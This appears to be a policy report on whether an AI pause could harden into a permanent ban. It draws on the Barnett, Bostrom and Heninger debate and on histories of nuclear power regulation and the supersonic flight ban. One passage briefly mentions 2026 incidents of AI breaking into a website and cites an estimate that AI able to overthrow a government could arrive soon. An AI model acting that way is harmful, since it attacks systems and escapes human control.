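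This would happen only if chipmakers kept improving and selling their products. A halt that also limited chips would create a smaller overhang, and governments could release that overhang gradually by raising the permitted size of training runs each year. Barnett thinks a very slow restart could do nearly as much harm as a ban. But a published schedule would have a predictable end, so it would not fit his definition of an indefinite pause.

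### Bostrom's worry about overshooting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did as much as anyone to persuade people that AI could be catastrophic, so his doubts about a ban attracted attention. In November 2023 he told UnHerd that it would be "tragic" if humanity never developed advanced AI. He had begun to worry about a "permafrost", in which AI became so stigmatised that nobody could say anything good about it and a permanent ban followed. He thought this was unlikely, but more likely than it had seemed a year earlier. Barnett's account is mostly about laws and incentives, while Bostrom's concern was that people would follow one another in condemning AI.

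In the same interview, Bostrom said that people should become slightly more worried about AI than they were, but no more than that. Some commentators left that out. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a response published online, criticises one who announced that he had "broken ranks" with those who warn about AI.

Bostrom's reason for wanting AI at all was based on the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. If synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) come first, humanity has to survive each of them and then AI as well. If AI comes first and goes well, it could help control the other two. On this view, a thousand-year delay isn't safe, because civilisation would face the other dangers while it waited. Bostrom added that people need time to prepare for AI, so sooner isn't always better.

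In early 2026 he published a paper on when to build superintelligence. Its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ordinary ageing and disease. People alive today will die without a medical revolution, so for their sake even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he tested, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly to the point where human-level AI is possible and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

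Barnett recounts that Bostrom held a very different view about twenty years before the pause debate, when he concluded that a delay of more than ten million years could be justified if it cut the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point. The conclusions differ largely because he counts different people's interests. The older calculation included the vast number of people who might live in the future, who would lose almost nothing if their era started late. *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, his 2026 paper, considers only people who already exist. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue this was the correct ethical view, or the one he would endorse after weighing everything.

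That qualification did not satisfy the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and writes that AI might kill him before he turns 65. He is one of the existing people whose interests the paper is meant to serve, so his objection doesn't rest on future generations. It seems to rest on how likely he thinks AI is to kill people alive today.

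Bostrom's paper also lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. In one, a brief moratorium "calcifies" into a permanent ban. Several others involve a backlash. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. If campaigners predict disaster and none arrives, the public may ignore their next warning. AI companies may also respond to the campaign by joining forces to play down the danger.

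An early pause could lead to either of two opposite outcomes, a backlash or a permafrost (a lasting ban). Voters who see the pause as a costly false alarm will want it to end. Those who hardly notice the cost, or who credit the pause for the absence of a disaster, may let it continue. *AI pause the case for ASAP*, an essay in favour of stopping immediately, lists the fear of a backlash among the usual reasons for waiting and finds all of those reasons questionable. The two dangers call for different precautions. An expiry date guards against a lasting ban, but if voters feel misled, it may only end the pause at the worst moment.

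### Whether a long ban would need a police state

Barnett and Belrose think a ban that lasted long enough would also threaten freedom. Barnett compares enforcing a ban to stopping tax havens. Most governments want to stop companies from moving profits to low-tax countries, but they have failed because any country that refuses to cooperate gains so much. A country that built advanced AI during a worldwide ban would gain far more, perhaps becoming richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Only something close to a world government could make every country comply, and creating one might mean war with those that refused.

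Cheating would also become cheaper over time. Barnett estimated from the human brain's computing power that developers might eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which cost about $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international agreement made chips eleven times as expensive, that trend would cancel the increase within roughly a decade. Researchers would meanwhile find methods that needed less computing. Barnett argued that to stop them, governments would have to monitor scientists and suppress what people normally regard as free speech.

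Barnett borrowed an image from Bostrom's earlier work to show where this could lead. In it, everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones, and officials watch the recording whenever software detects something suspicious. Barnett doubted that a society could easily give up such habits after the ban ended, noting that people in the former East Germany still vote differently from those in the west.

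Belrose feared the same outcome from a pause that every country joined. Belrose thought a tyranny that nobody could overthrow would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Jeffrey Heninger, who studies technologies that societies have declined to pursue, thinks AI could stall without a catastrophe or a dystopia, as nuclear power did in America. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, he imagines telling someone in 1978 that the country would start almost no new nuclear plants for 45 years. That person might have guessed that the cause would be a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian state. The actual cause was steadily tightening regulation, which made new reactors uneconomical while the rest of the economy kept growing.

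One of Heninger's reasons is that a few cities usually produce most of an industry's new ideas, because they have skilled people, investors and reliable laws in one place. If regulation destroys such a cluster, it seldom reappears abroad, and countries that break international rules rarely attract the people who made it work. Heninger notes that Russia and China approved vaccines before Western regulators did during the pandemic, but their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West. Since copying is much easier than inventing, a ban on developing new kinds of AI would be more likely to succeed than a ban on systems whose files are already circulating.

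At several stages of making advanced chips, only one or a few companies in the world can do the work, so governments could monitor a small number of factories and large buyers. Heninger adds that American law reaches far beyond American territory. For example, Swiss police arrested football officials in a US corruption case.

In one of Heninger's less encouraging examples, the Soviet Union signed treaties against developing biological weapons but kept developing them in secret. He acknowledges this and says that effective bans take concerted effort. He also argued that politicians would not be desperate to cheat on an AI ban, because they had no way to tell promises about AI from ordinary hype. That was easier to believe in 2023, before AI became so valuable to companies and armed forces.

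Falling training costs are the most serious objection to Heninger's view. He replies that algorithms would improve much more slowly under a ban because money and talented people would move to other industries. As a rough calculation, if the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the middle of Barnett's range, and algorithms stop improving, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $6 million after ten years and $400,000 after twenty. Barnett also cites an estimate, which he calls very uncertain, that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result in image recognition every nine months. If algorithms for all AI improved at that pace during the ban, and computing prices kept falling too, the same model would cost about $600 after ten years.

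If the model cost $6 million, inspectors could still look for a fairly small number of well-funded projects, but at $600 they would have to watch almost everyone who owned a computer. Heninger is right that the cost would fall more slowly if researchers left the field, but AI systems can now do some of the research. A halt that left existing models in use would have to stop people from using them to find better algorithms. Even if algorithms stopped improving, cheaper chips would make the $100 million model affordable for wealthy individuals in about two decades, unless governments restricted chips as well.

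Barnett and Heninger disagree less about the next few decades than their language suggests. Barnett wrote that a global police state was plausibly the only way to sustain a pause beyond a few decades. Heninger says most of his historical cases lasted about 50 years. He reports that Barnett thinks a regulatory ratchet within existing institutions might pause AI for that long, but that a 1,000-year pause would need something more dramatic. Heninger doubts that a police state would survive 1,000 years any more easily than ordinary regulation, because each generation has to persuade the next that the institution is worth keeping.

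Barnett would accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the arguments for one were too abstract, and he noted that GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. The incidents of 2026 provided some of the evidence he had found missing, although breaking into a website is far less serious than killing everyone. According to Patel, Christiano now gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. People who share that estimate will accept more intrusive enforcement than Barnett would have in 2023.

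### Which failure is likelier

Barnett estimated the chance of a lasting restriction but not the chance of too little restriction. His range left a 50% to 90% chance that no lasting restriction would appear, in which case governments might regulate AI well, badly or hardly at all. He expected every relevant country to adopt some rules as AI became more impressive. In December 2026 a lasting ban was still a forecast, and the United States, judging by its laws, had too little restriction. States had passed disclosure laws, but Congress had not given any agency the power to block a dangerous model.

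The demand for proof can also work against regulation. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments which insist on very strong evidence before regulating will systematically neglect some risks. Barnett's complaint was that developers could never prove a system safe enough to end a halt. When the evidence is thin, the side that has to supply the proof tends to lose, whether that is regulators trying to show danger or companies trying to show safety.

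Weak regulation could also lead to a lasting ban. Germany's moratorium followed a nuclear accident, and a disaster caused by weakly regulated AI could frighten voters into accepting a ban they would have rejected a month earlier. Legislators would then write the law in a hurry, with little patience for exemptions or expiry dates. People who mainly fear a lasting ban therefore have a reason to want effective rules for the most dangerous systems before such a disaster.

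## Nuclear power and the growth of regulation and opposition

Regulation only partly explains the stagnation of American nuclear power, though Barnett and Heninger both blame it. Utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, largely because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. Regulation made the reactors already under construction much more expensive and made a recovery harder, but Germany's phase-out is a clearer case of a ban.

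### From forecast to standstill

In the 1960s American utilities expected nuclear power to become their main source of electricity. Demand was growing by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in ten years, and manufacturers sold some early plants at fixed prices and absorbed the losses. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, predicted that reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, a lower figure than in its previous forecast, according to AI Impacts. The actual share has been about a fifth since the late 1980s. The federal Energy Information Administration put it at about 18% for 2025.

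Opponents won a court case in 1971. The Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland would take cooling water from Chesapeake Bay and return it warmer, and local groups feared for the bay's wildlife. They sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, a new law that made federal agencies study the environmental effects of major decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission had told its licensing boards to consider most of those effects only if somebody raised them. A federal appeals court ruled that the boards had to weigh them for every plant. Licensing slowed while the commission rewrote its rules.

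In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. Utilities argued that the ban was preempted, because federal law leaves radiation safety to the national government. The Supreme Court upheld the state law in 1983, accepting that California wanted to protect customers from the cost of plants that might have to close when they ran out of room for waste. The United States still has no permanent repository for this waste, so a condition that sounded temporary has blocked new plants in California for 50 years.

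On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the fuel melted. The containment building held in most of the radioactivity, and most later studies found no clear rise in cancer nearby. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation in 1975, stopped issuing operating licences for ten months. It also began requiring an approved evacuation plan before a plant could open.

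Utilities went on finishing reactors they had started earlier, so nuclear output kept rising through the 1980s. But they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. After those older projects, the next reactors that companies started and later opened were two new units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where construction began in 2013.

### Who opposed nuclear power, and how they won

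The anti-nuclear movement began with local disputes. In the early 1960s, residents near Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, fought a reactor planned close to the San Andreas fault until the utility gave up, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Most local groups wanted to stop one plant. Friends of the Earth, founded in 1969, opposed nuclear power altogether, while the Union of Concerned Scientists criticized weak emergency cooling systems and pressed for stricter standards. Younger protesters occupied construction sites, and police arrested more than 1,400 of them at Seabrook, New Hampshire, in 1977.

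Other opponents cared mainly about money. Consumer advocates didn't want households to pay for plants they might not need. EIA's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) also lists businesses that sold competing fuels, especially coal, among the likely sources of opposition. Coal companies were the "bootleggers" in this coalition, meaning that they stood to profit from restrictions on nuclear power.

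These groups never won a national vote against nuclear power, but the approval process gave them many chances to stop or delay individual plants. A utility needed one federal licence to build a plant and another to operate it, and opponents could call witnesses and appeal at both stages. By the second stage, the company was paying interest on hundreds of millions of dollars, so even an unsuccessful challenge could be very costly. Activists learned reactor engineering and regulatory law, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes, and could point to specific faults in each plant.

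A utility usually had to show a state agency that customers needed a new nuclear plant. By the end of 1982, state agencies had forced the cancellation of six reactors by refusing certificates. State commissions also set electricity prices, so they could make shareholders bear part of the cost of a failed project.

The evacuation rule gave local governments another way to stop a plant. In 1983 Suffolk County, on New York's Long Island, concluded that people near the Shoreham plant could not evacuate safely and refused to take part in an emergency plan. The owner finished the plant anyway, for more than $5 billion, but never ran it commercially. In 1989 it agreed to sell Shoreham to the state for one dollar. By then the NRC had changed the rule to let a utility write its own plan if local officials refused, which allowed Seabrook to open in 1990.

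Public anger stopped the NRC from relaxing a much less important rule. Around 1990 the NRC proposed to stop regulating some materials that would expose any one person to less than 1 millirem of radiation a year. The average American receives about 620 millirem a year from all sources. At public meetings, people called for the commissioners to resign or face prosecution, and five states banned the waste from their landfills, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). The NRC suspended the policy.

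### Did regulation stop the orders?

The EIA study counted the reactors that American utilities ordered and cancelled each year.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

Reactor orders collapsed in 1975, and utilities had cancelled 52 reactors by the end of 1978, three months before the Three Mile Island accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013) put the share of cancellations before the accident at 40%. That is lower than these figures suggest because their total includes cancellations up to 2010.

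The 1973 oil crisis and the recession that followed caused much of the nuclear industry's decline. Growth in electricity demand fell from 7% a year to about 3%, according to an online essay by Koomey and Hultman on Three Mile Island's role in the decline. At the lower rate, demand rises by only a third during a ten-year construction project. Utilities normally aim for 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand requires. By 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed near or above 30% until 1984. Interest rates also reached about 20% around 1980, which hurt nuclear power badly because most of a plant's cost comes before it sells any electricity.

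EIA collected the reasons for all 100 cancellations from regulators' written decisions or from the utilities. Lower demand forecasts contributed to about half, and trouble raising money contributed to 44. Changing regulations and licensing delays contributed to 37, but were never the only reason. For 18 reactors, another source of power had become cheaper. Most cancellations had several causes, and EIA warned that the reasons utilities gave might not be the real ones. Managers would probably rather blame regulators than admit to a bad forecast, so regulation's share could be smaller than they reported.

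Slower demand doesn't fully explain the cancellations, because over the same years utilities cancelled only 39 fossil-fuel plants, which together had about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors. Reactors took longer to build, needed more borrowed money and had uncertain final costs, and regulation made all three problems worse.

Regulation was also growing well before the Three Mile Island accident. The number of federal guides on acceptable reactor design rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. According to a 1980 study cited by the Institute for Progress, new regulation increased the cost of a plant by 176% between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. So the early cancellations show that the accident didn't start the decline, but they don't rule out regulation as a cause.

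Rules that changed during construction did the most harm. A new fire or earthquake standard could force a builder to remove finished pipes, redesign the supports and send crews home while engineers checked the drawings. Companies had made themselves more vulnerable to such changes by starting some reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete. In a 1980 study of construction workers, each lost about 11 hours a week to missing tools and materials, 8 to crowding and poor coordination, and nearly 6 to redoing work. New rules caused some of the repeated work, but management was mostly to blame for the shortage of tools.

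Delay and high interest rates each made the other more expensive. Suppose a plant needs $5 billion of labour and materials and the utility borrows at 10%. If the utility spreads the spending evenly over five years, it will owe about $6.1 billion when the plant opens. If new rules or lawsuits stretch the same spending over ten years, it will owe about $8 billion. Nobody can divide the extra $1.9 billion between regulation and interest rates, because either alone would have added much less.

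### What the cost studies found

In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) tested whether nuclear power becomes expensive everywhere. They collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all reactors ever built. Costs rose unusually fast in the United States, rose more mildly in many other countries, and fell steadily in South Korea. The Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group where two of the three worked, notes that a single South Korean utility designs, builds and runs all the country's reactors.

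Energy researchers Koomey, Hultman and Grubler rejected much of this in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (2016). Lovering and her co-authors had used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if a reactor were built in one night. This hides much of what delays add to the cost. South Korea was the only country where costs fell in recent decades, and its figures came from the utility without an independent audit. The critics also calculated that the French construction total should have been €106 billion including interest, rather than the €73 billion given in the study's source.

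The two sides agree that costs depend heavily on each country's institutions. France built 58 reactors between 1970 and 2000, more cheaply and quickly than the United States did. Both countries applied the same basic principle of keeping radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, but France's state-owned utility saved design improvements for the next series of plants. American plants had many owners and designs, and regulators often ordered changes during construction. Strict standards can therefore be affordable if they stay the same while a plant is being built.

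*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examines the American increase in more detail. Across 107 plants, costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, whereas experience usually makes a technology cheaper. Costs rose even within four standard designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. The paper also compares 61 kinds of cost for one standard design in 1976 and 1987. Engineering, supervision and other indirect costs caused 72% of the increase between those years.

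To find out why costs rose, they studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor. They attributed roughly 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to inspections and other safety procedures that interrupted work, another 30% to design changes, and most of the remaining 40% or so to falling productivity with no direct link to safety rules.

The Institute for Progress misreads the 30% as the minimum that regulation added to the cost of whole plants between 1976 and 1988. The figure covers a single building over a longer period, and the part of that building's cost that the team modelled made up only 3% to 4% of a plant's total. But regulation may have caused more than 30% of the increase in the building's cost, because safety goals influenced some of the design changes. The study doesn't give a figure for regulation's effect on the cost of a whole plant.

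Slower demand and expensive borrowing explain the end of the ordering boom better than regulation does. Regulation played a larger part in the industry's later failure to recover, along with cheap natural gas and a 1978 law that opened electricity generation to independent companies. Regulated utilities could often pass the cost of a failed reactor on to their customers, but few private investors in a competitive market were willing to risk bearing that loss themselves.

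### Germany's three-month halt

Germany had chosen to abandon nuclear power long before 2011. Its anti-nuclear movement grew out of a local fight in the 1970s against a plant at Wyhl, in the south-west, and helped create the Green Party. No company began building a reactor there after 1982. In 2002 a government of Social Democrats and Greens banned new plants and limited how much more electricity each existing reactor could produce. Under that plan, the last reactor would have closed in the early 2020s. Angela Merkel's government kept the ban on new plants, but in late 2010 it extended the lives of existing ones by an average of 12 years.

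A few months later, in March 2011, a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Large protests followed in Germany. Merkel suspended the extension for three months and took the seven oldest reactors offline; an eighth was already out of service. Within two weeks her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed since 1953, to a coalition led by the Greens. By the end of June parliament had voted by a large majority to close those eight reactors for good and the other nine by the end of 2022. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted gas supplies, the government kept the last three open until 15 April 2023.

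The moratorium lasted, but it's a weaker example of a temporary halt becoming permanent than Barnett suggests. It cancelled an extension of the reactors' operating lives that was only months old and returned Germany to roughly the phase-out timetable it had adopted in 2002. A country without such a plan or a party founded to carry it out might have restarted its reactors after three months. Japan, where the accident happened, shut down all its reactors and has since restarted some.

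*Efficacy of AI Activism* estimates that protests raised the chance of the German phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. The estimate is one person's judgement after a few hours of research, but it seems reasonable that decades of campaigning mattered more than the 2011 marches. German courts later found that officials had acted unlawfully in ordering one plant to close temporarily, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation for the phase-out. By then the plants were unlikely to reopen.

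### The cost in lives and money

Coal smoke kills far more people than reactors do, so closing a reactor can lead to more deaths if coal replaces it. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from German power stations to model how the system would have run without the closures that followed Fukushima. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. According to a summary by AI Impacts, closing about half the country's reactors caused 1,100 early deaths from air pollution, $1.6 billion in extra operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage each year. Germany gained about $0.2 billion a year from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents.

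The deaths are estimated from models of how pollution affects health, since doctors cannot trace individual deaths to a closed reactor. The result also depends on what else Germany would have done. If the phase-out persuaded politicians to build wind and solar power sooner, its true cost is lower than estimated. The $0.2 billion figure is based on average accident risk, and many voters would not accept it as the value of avoiding a small chance of losing a whole region.

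AI Impacts makes a rougher calculation for the United States, assuming that reactors supplied another fifth of the country's electricity, or about 800 terawatt-hours a year. It uses death rates of 25 per terawatt-hour for coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. Replacing coal would therefore save about 20,000 lives a year, and replacing gas a little over 2,000. The coal figure fits the 1980s and 1990s better than today, because coal's share of American electricity fell from 45% in 2010 to 20% in 2022. A saving of $16 billion a year on electricity is less certain, since it assumes that better regulation would make nuclear power much cheaper than coal.

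The largest estimates cover the whole world. The economists Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang calculated in 2024 that the decline in reactor construction after the 1986 Chernobyl accident led to the loss of 318 million years of life, 141 million of them in the United States. Chernobyl seems unlikely to have caused so much of the American loss, because utilities there had ordered no reactors since 1978. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang 2017) also finds large losses, and concludes that costs stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s. But Koomey and his co-authors object to drawing lessons from the fall in costs among the earliest American plants, which were smaller than later ones and sometimes sold at fixed prices.

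Even the lower estimates suggest that abandoning reactors led to many deaths. But they don't show that regulators should have approved the reactors of the 1970s without changes. A country could have kept the stricter standards and still built more plants, as France did.

### What the stricter rules achieved

Early reactors needed better regulation. Designers had not considered earthquakes before the fight over Bodega Bay, and engineers thought a meltdown was almost impossible until one happened at Three Mile Island. After that accident, the NRC tightened its requirements for operator training, control-room design and emergency planning, and placed more of its own inspectors at plants.

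The industry also began to police itself. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff to inspect and grade each plant. The reports are confidential, but chief executives hear how their plants compare with others. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a company with poor grades pays more even if it has not had an accident. After regulators closed Pennsylvania's Peach Bottom plant in 1987 because operators had slept on duty, INPO criticised the owner so severely that its top executives soon left.

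Utilities had a strong reason to cooperate, because another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes shared reputation as a collective action problem, in which one company can save money by taking a risk that could harm its whole industry. INPO made it harder for a company to take such risks unnoticed.

American plants have since operated for more than 4,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without another meltdown. Their output also rose from less than 60% of the maximum around 1980 to about 90% in the 2000s, which helps explain how nuclear power kept its fifth of the market with so few new reactors. Well-maintained reactors break down less often, so once a plant was open, good maintenance made it both safer and more profitable.

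It is hard to separate INPO's contribution from the NRC's, or from the effect of experience. Neither organisation was infallible. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found damage that inspectors had missed for years. Leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressurised water.

### How much has been reversed

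Governments have recently removed many of the legal barriers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. He also told it to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk. His administration aims to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners, which worried people who think a regulator must be independent to be credible after an accident.

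Several states have repealed their moratoriums, including Wisconsin in 2016, Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022. Illinois allowed small reactors in 2023 and large ones in January 2026. California has extended the life of its last plant, Diablo Canyon, but the waste condition in its 1976 law has still not been met. In Europe, Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. Germany has started dismantling its closed reactors, so a new government there could not reverse the phase-out just by changing the law.

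Some American owners are trying to reopen closed plants, including the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which shut in 2019 because it was losing money and now has a contract to supply Microsoft. Building new plants is much harder. In the 1990s a reform replaced the two federal licences with one, so that a company would know before construction that regulators accepted its design. But Vogtle's builders still needed several extra approvals whenever they had to depart from that design on site.

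Vogtle's two new reactors opened in 2023 and 2024, years late and at more than twice their original budget. Utilities in South Carolina abandoned a similar pair in 2017 after spending $9 billion. After decades with almost no new projects, few American companies knew how to meet nuclear standards. At Vogtle, misplaced steel bars in the concrete caused a six-month delay.

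## Supersonic flight and the ban on flying faster than sound over land

Builders of supersonic airliners faced a much simpler rule than American reactor builders, who had to keep up with hundreds of changing requirements. Since 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has barred civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. The FAA wanted to prevent noise, but it limited speed, so a company gained nothing by building a quieter aircraft. The rule is an unusually clear example of a proxy restriction, which limits something easy to measure instead of the harm itself. For AI, the equivalent might be a limit on data centres. The rule lasted half a century, though it probably did less to end supersonic travel than its critics suppose.

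### Why supersonic aircraft make a boom

A flying aircraft pushes air aside, and the changes in pressure spread outwards as sound. If the aircraft moves faster than sound, these changes pile up into shock waves. On the way down, the shock waves merge into two, one from the nose and one from the tail (FAA, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight*, 2026). People on the ground hear a crack like thunder.

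The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it flies faster than sound, not just at the moment it passes that speed, and everyone in a strip of land underneath hears it. The strip is roughly a mile wide for every 1,000 feet of altitude, so an airliner at 50,000 feet would disturb a strip about 50 miles wide. On a coast-to-coast flight, the strip would cover about 4% of the mainland United States. At the country's average population density in 1970, about eight million people would have heard the boom from each flight.

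Designers in the 1960s could do little about the sonic boom. Flying higher weakened it but widened the strip of ground it reached. A lighter aircraft would have made a weaker boom, but an airliner had to carry a large cabin and enough fuel to cross an ocean. Theorists thought that a carefully shaped aircraft could keep its shock waves from merging, but nobody proved this in flight until 2003.

### The Oklahoma City tests

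The FAA wanted to know how many sonic booms people would accept. From 3 February 1964, Air Force jets flew over Oklahoma City at supersonic speed up to eight times a day, usually starting at seven in the morning. They produced 1,253 booms in six months. The FAA had picked a friendly city, since it and the Air Force were the area's largest employers. Jalopnik's *Why The Air Force Bombarded Oklahoma City With Sonic Booms* accuses the FAA of choosing it to get the result it wanted.

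Interviewers from the University of Chicago's National Opinion Research Center questioned almost 3,000 residents three times during the tests. *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reports that in the first round, more than 90% thought they could learn to live with eight booms a day. By the last round, 73% thought so and about a quarter said they could not. The Air Force had made the booms stronger towards the end, so the survey can't show whether people were tiring of the booms or objecting to louder ones.

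Residents filed more than 15,000 complaints and about 4,900 claims for damage, mostly to glass and plaster. The government rejected 94% of the claims, which made people angrier. According to Avgeekery's *FAA's Operation Bongo Mark 2*, the booms broke 147 windows in two of the city's buildings. The FAA ended the tests early.

Officials stressed that most people could tolerate the booms. But if people across the country had reacted as residents of Oklahoma City did, about two million would have found the noise from eight daily flights along one coast-to-coast route intolerable. An airline would also have wanted to fly at night, which the Air Force had mostly avoided.

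### Congress stops paying for the American airliner

President Kennedy announced in 1963 that the government would help develop a supersonic airliner, and Boeing later won the contract to design it. Britain and France were already working on Concorde. The American government agreed to pay most of the development cost, so Congress had to approve more money every year. Opponents could therefore stop the airliner with a single vote in each chamber, whereas opponents of nuclear power had to fight reactors one at a time.

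Opponents of the supersonic airliner had different reasons for wanting to stop it. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and campaigned through newspaper advertisements. The Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth also worried about noise around airports and damage to the upper atmosphere. Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, known for attacking wasteful spending, asked why taxpayers should subsidise fast travel for the rich. Economists with views as different as Milton Friedman's and Paul Samuelson's also opposed the subsidy.

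The airliner's supporters, who included President Nixon, Boeing and several trade unions, argued that it would create jobs and keep America ahead of Europe. To calm fears about noise, the administration promised that the aircraft would not fly supersonically over land. That promise made the subsidy harder to defend, because it ruled out supersonic flights on routes such as New York to Los Angeles, which might have helped the airliner pay for itself.

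In March 1971 the House voted 215 to 204 to end the funding, and the Senate agreed by 51 to 46. Supporters briefly revived the project in the House that May, but the Senate again refused to fund it. Like the senators who removed the freeze on state AI laws in 2025, the winning side only had to agree on what to reject, so Proxmire and Shurcliff never had to settle how loud a sonic boom the law should allow.

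Congress had not banned anything, so Boeing could have continued with private money. But it stopped work, which suggests that few investors expected the aircraft to make a profit. A ban that the FAA had proposed in 1970 but not yet adopted may have partly influenced investors' expectations.

### A speed limit in place of a noise limit

The FAA adopted the ban in March 1973, two years after the vote. It said at the time that it did not object to supersonic speed as such. Researchers had not found an acceptable level of boom, and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was poor. A speed limit was also much easier to enforce, since a pilot can read speed from an instrument, while measuring a boom takes microphones on the ground.

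Those were good reasons in 1973. The FAA foresaw that aircraft might fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it created permits partly so that someone could demonstrate this. But the permits covered only individual aircraft in limited areas, for research and testing, so a company that proved its aircraft was quiet still couldn't sell tickets for a supersonic flight across the country. The rule also had no expiry date, and it didn't require the agency to reconsider once the technology improved.

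The alternative was a performance standard, which sets the required result and leaves the method open. For a sonic boom, the standard could limit the sudden rise in air pressure at ground level, measured in pounds per square foot (psf). Concorde's boom was about 2 psf. The table compares the speed limit with two possible noise limits. The FAA has now proposed the stricter one. The looser one and the figure for the specially shaped jet are invented for comparison.

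| Aircraft over land | Pressure rise on the ground | Speed limit of Mach 1 (the speed of sound) | Noise limit of 0.11 psf | Noise limit of 0.5 psf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde at full speed | About 2 psf | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Jet shaped to make a soft thump | 0.3 psf | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Jet whose boom bends away before it reaches the ground | Below 0.11 psf | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |

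Under the speed limit, a manufacturer could spend a billion dollars reducing its boom from 2 psf to 0.3 and still face the same ban as Concorde. A noise limit gives it a reason to spend the money, if engineers can meet the limit. A very strict noise limit may keep out almost as many aircraft as a speed limit.

### How much the ban mattered

Sixteen airlines had taken 74 options on Concorde, which reserved places in the queue without committing them to buy. Pan Am and TWA, the most important American customers, gave up theirs in January 1973, two months before the FAA adopted its ban. They expected the ban by then, but they also had doubts about the aircraft itself. Concorde carried about 100 passengers and burned roughly as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a Boeing 747 carrying four times as many. It could not cross the Pacific without refuelling. Oil prices then rose about fourfold within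 a year.

In the end only the state airlines of Britain and France bought Concorde. British Airways eventually made an operating profit on its Concorde flights, but the two governments never recovered the money they spent developing the aircraft.

Concorde did best between Europe and New York. The American ban hardly affected that ocean route, yet no one built a successor to fly it. If the ban had been the main obstacle, some company would probably have tried again over the Atlantic.

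The ban still shrank an already small market. If an airliner costs $10 billion to develop, the manufacturer has to recover $100 million from each plane if it sells 100, but only $20 million if it sells 500. Losing the American overland routes would therefore have raised the price even for airlines that only wanted to cross oceans. Other countries also restricted sonic booms, so repealing the American ban earlier would not have allowed supersonic flight over land everywhere.

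Concorde had little to offer over land. In 1979 and 1980, Braniff, a Texas airline, flew Concordes between Washington and Dallas at just under the speed of sound. Passengers sat in a cramped cabin and arrived only slightly sooner than on an ordinary jet, and Braniff soon dropped the route.

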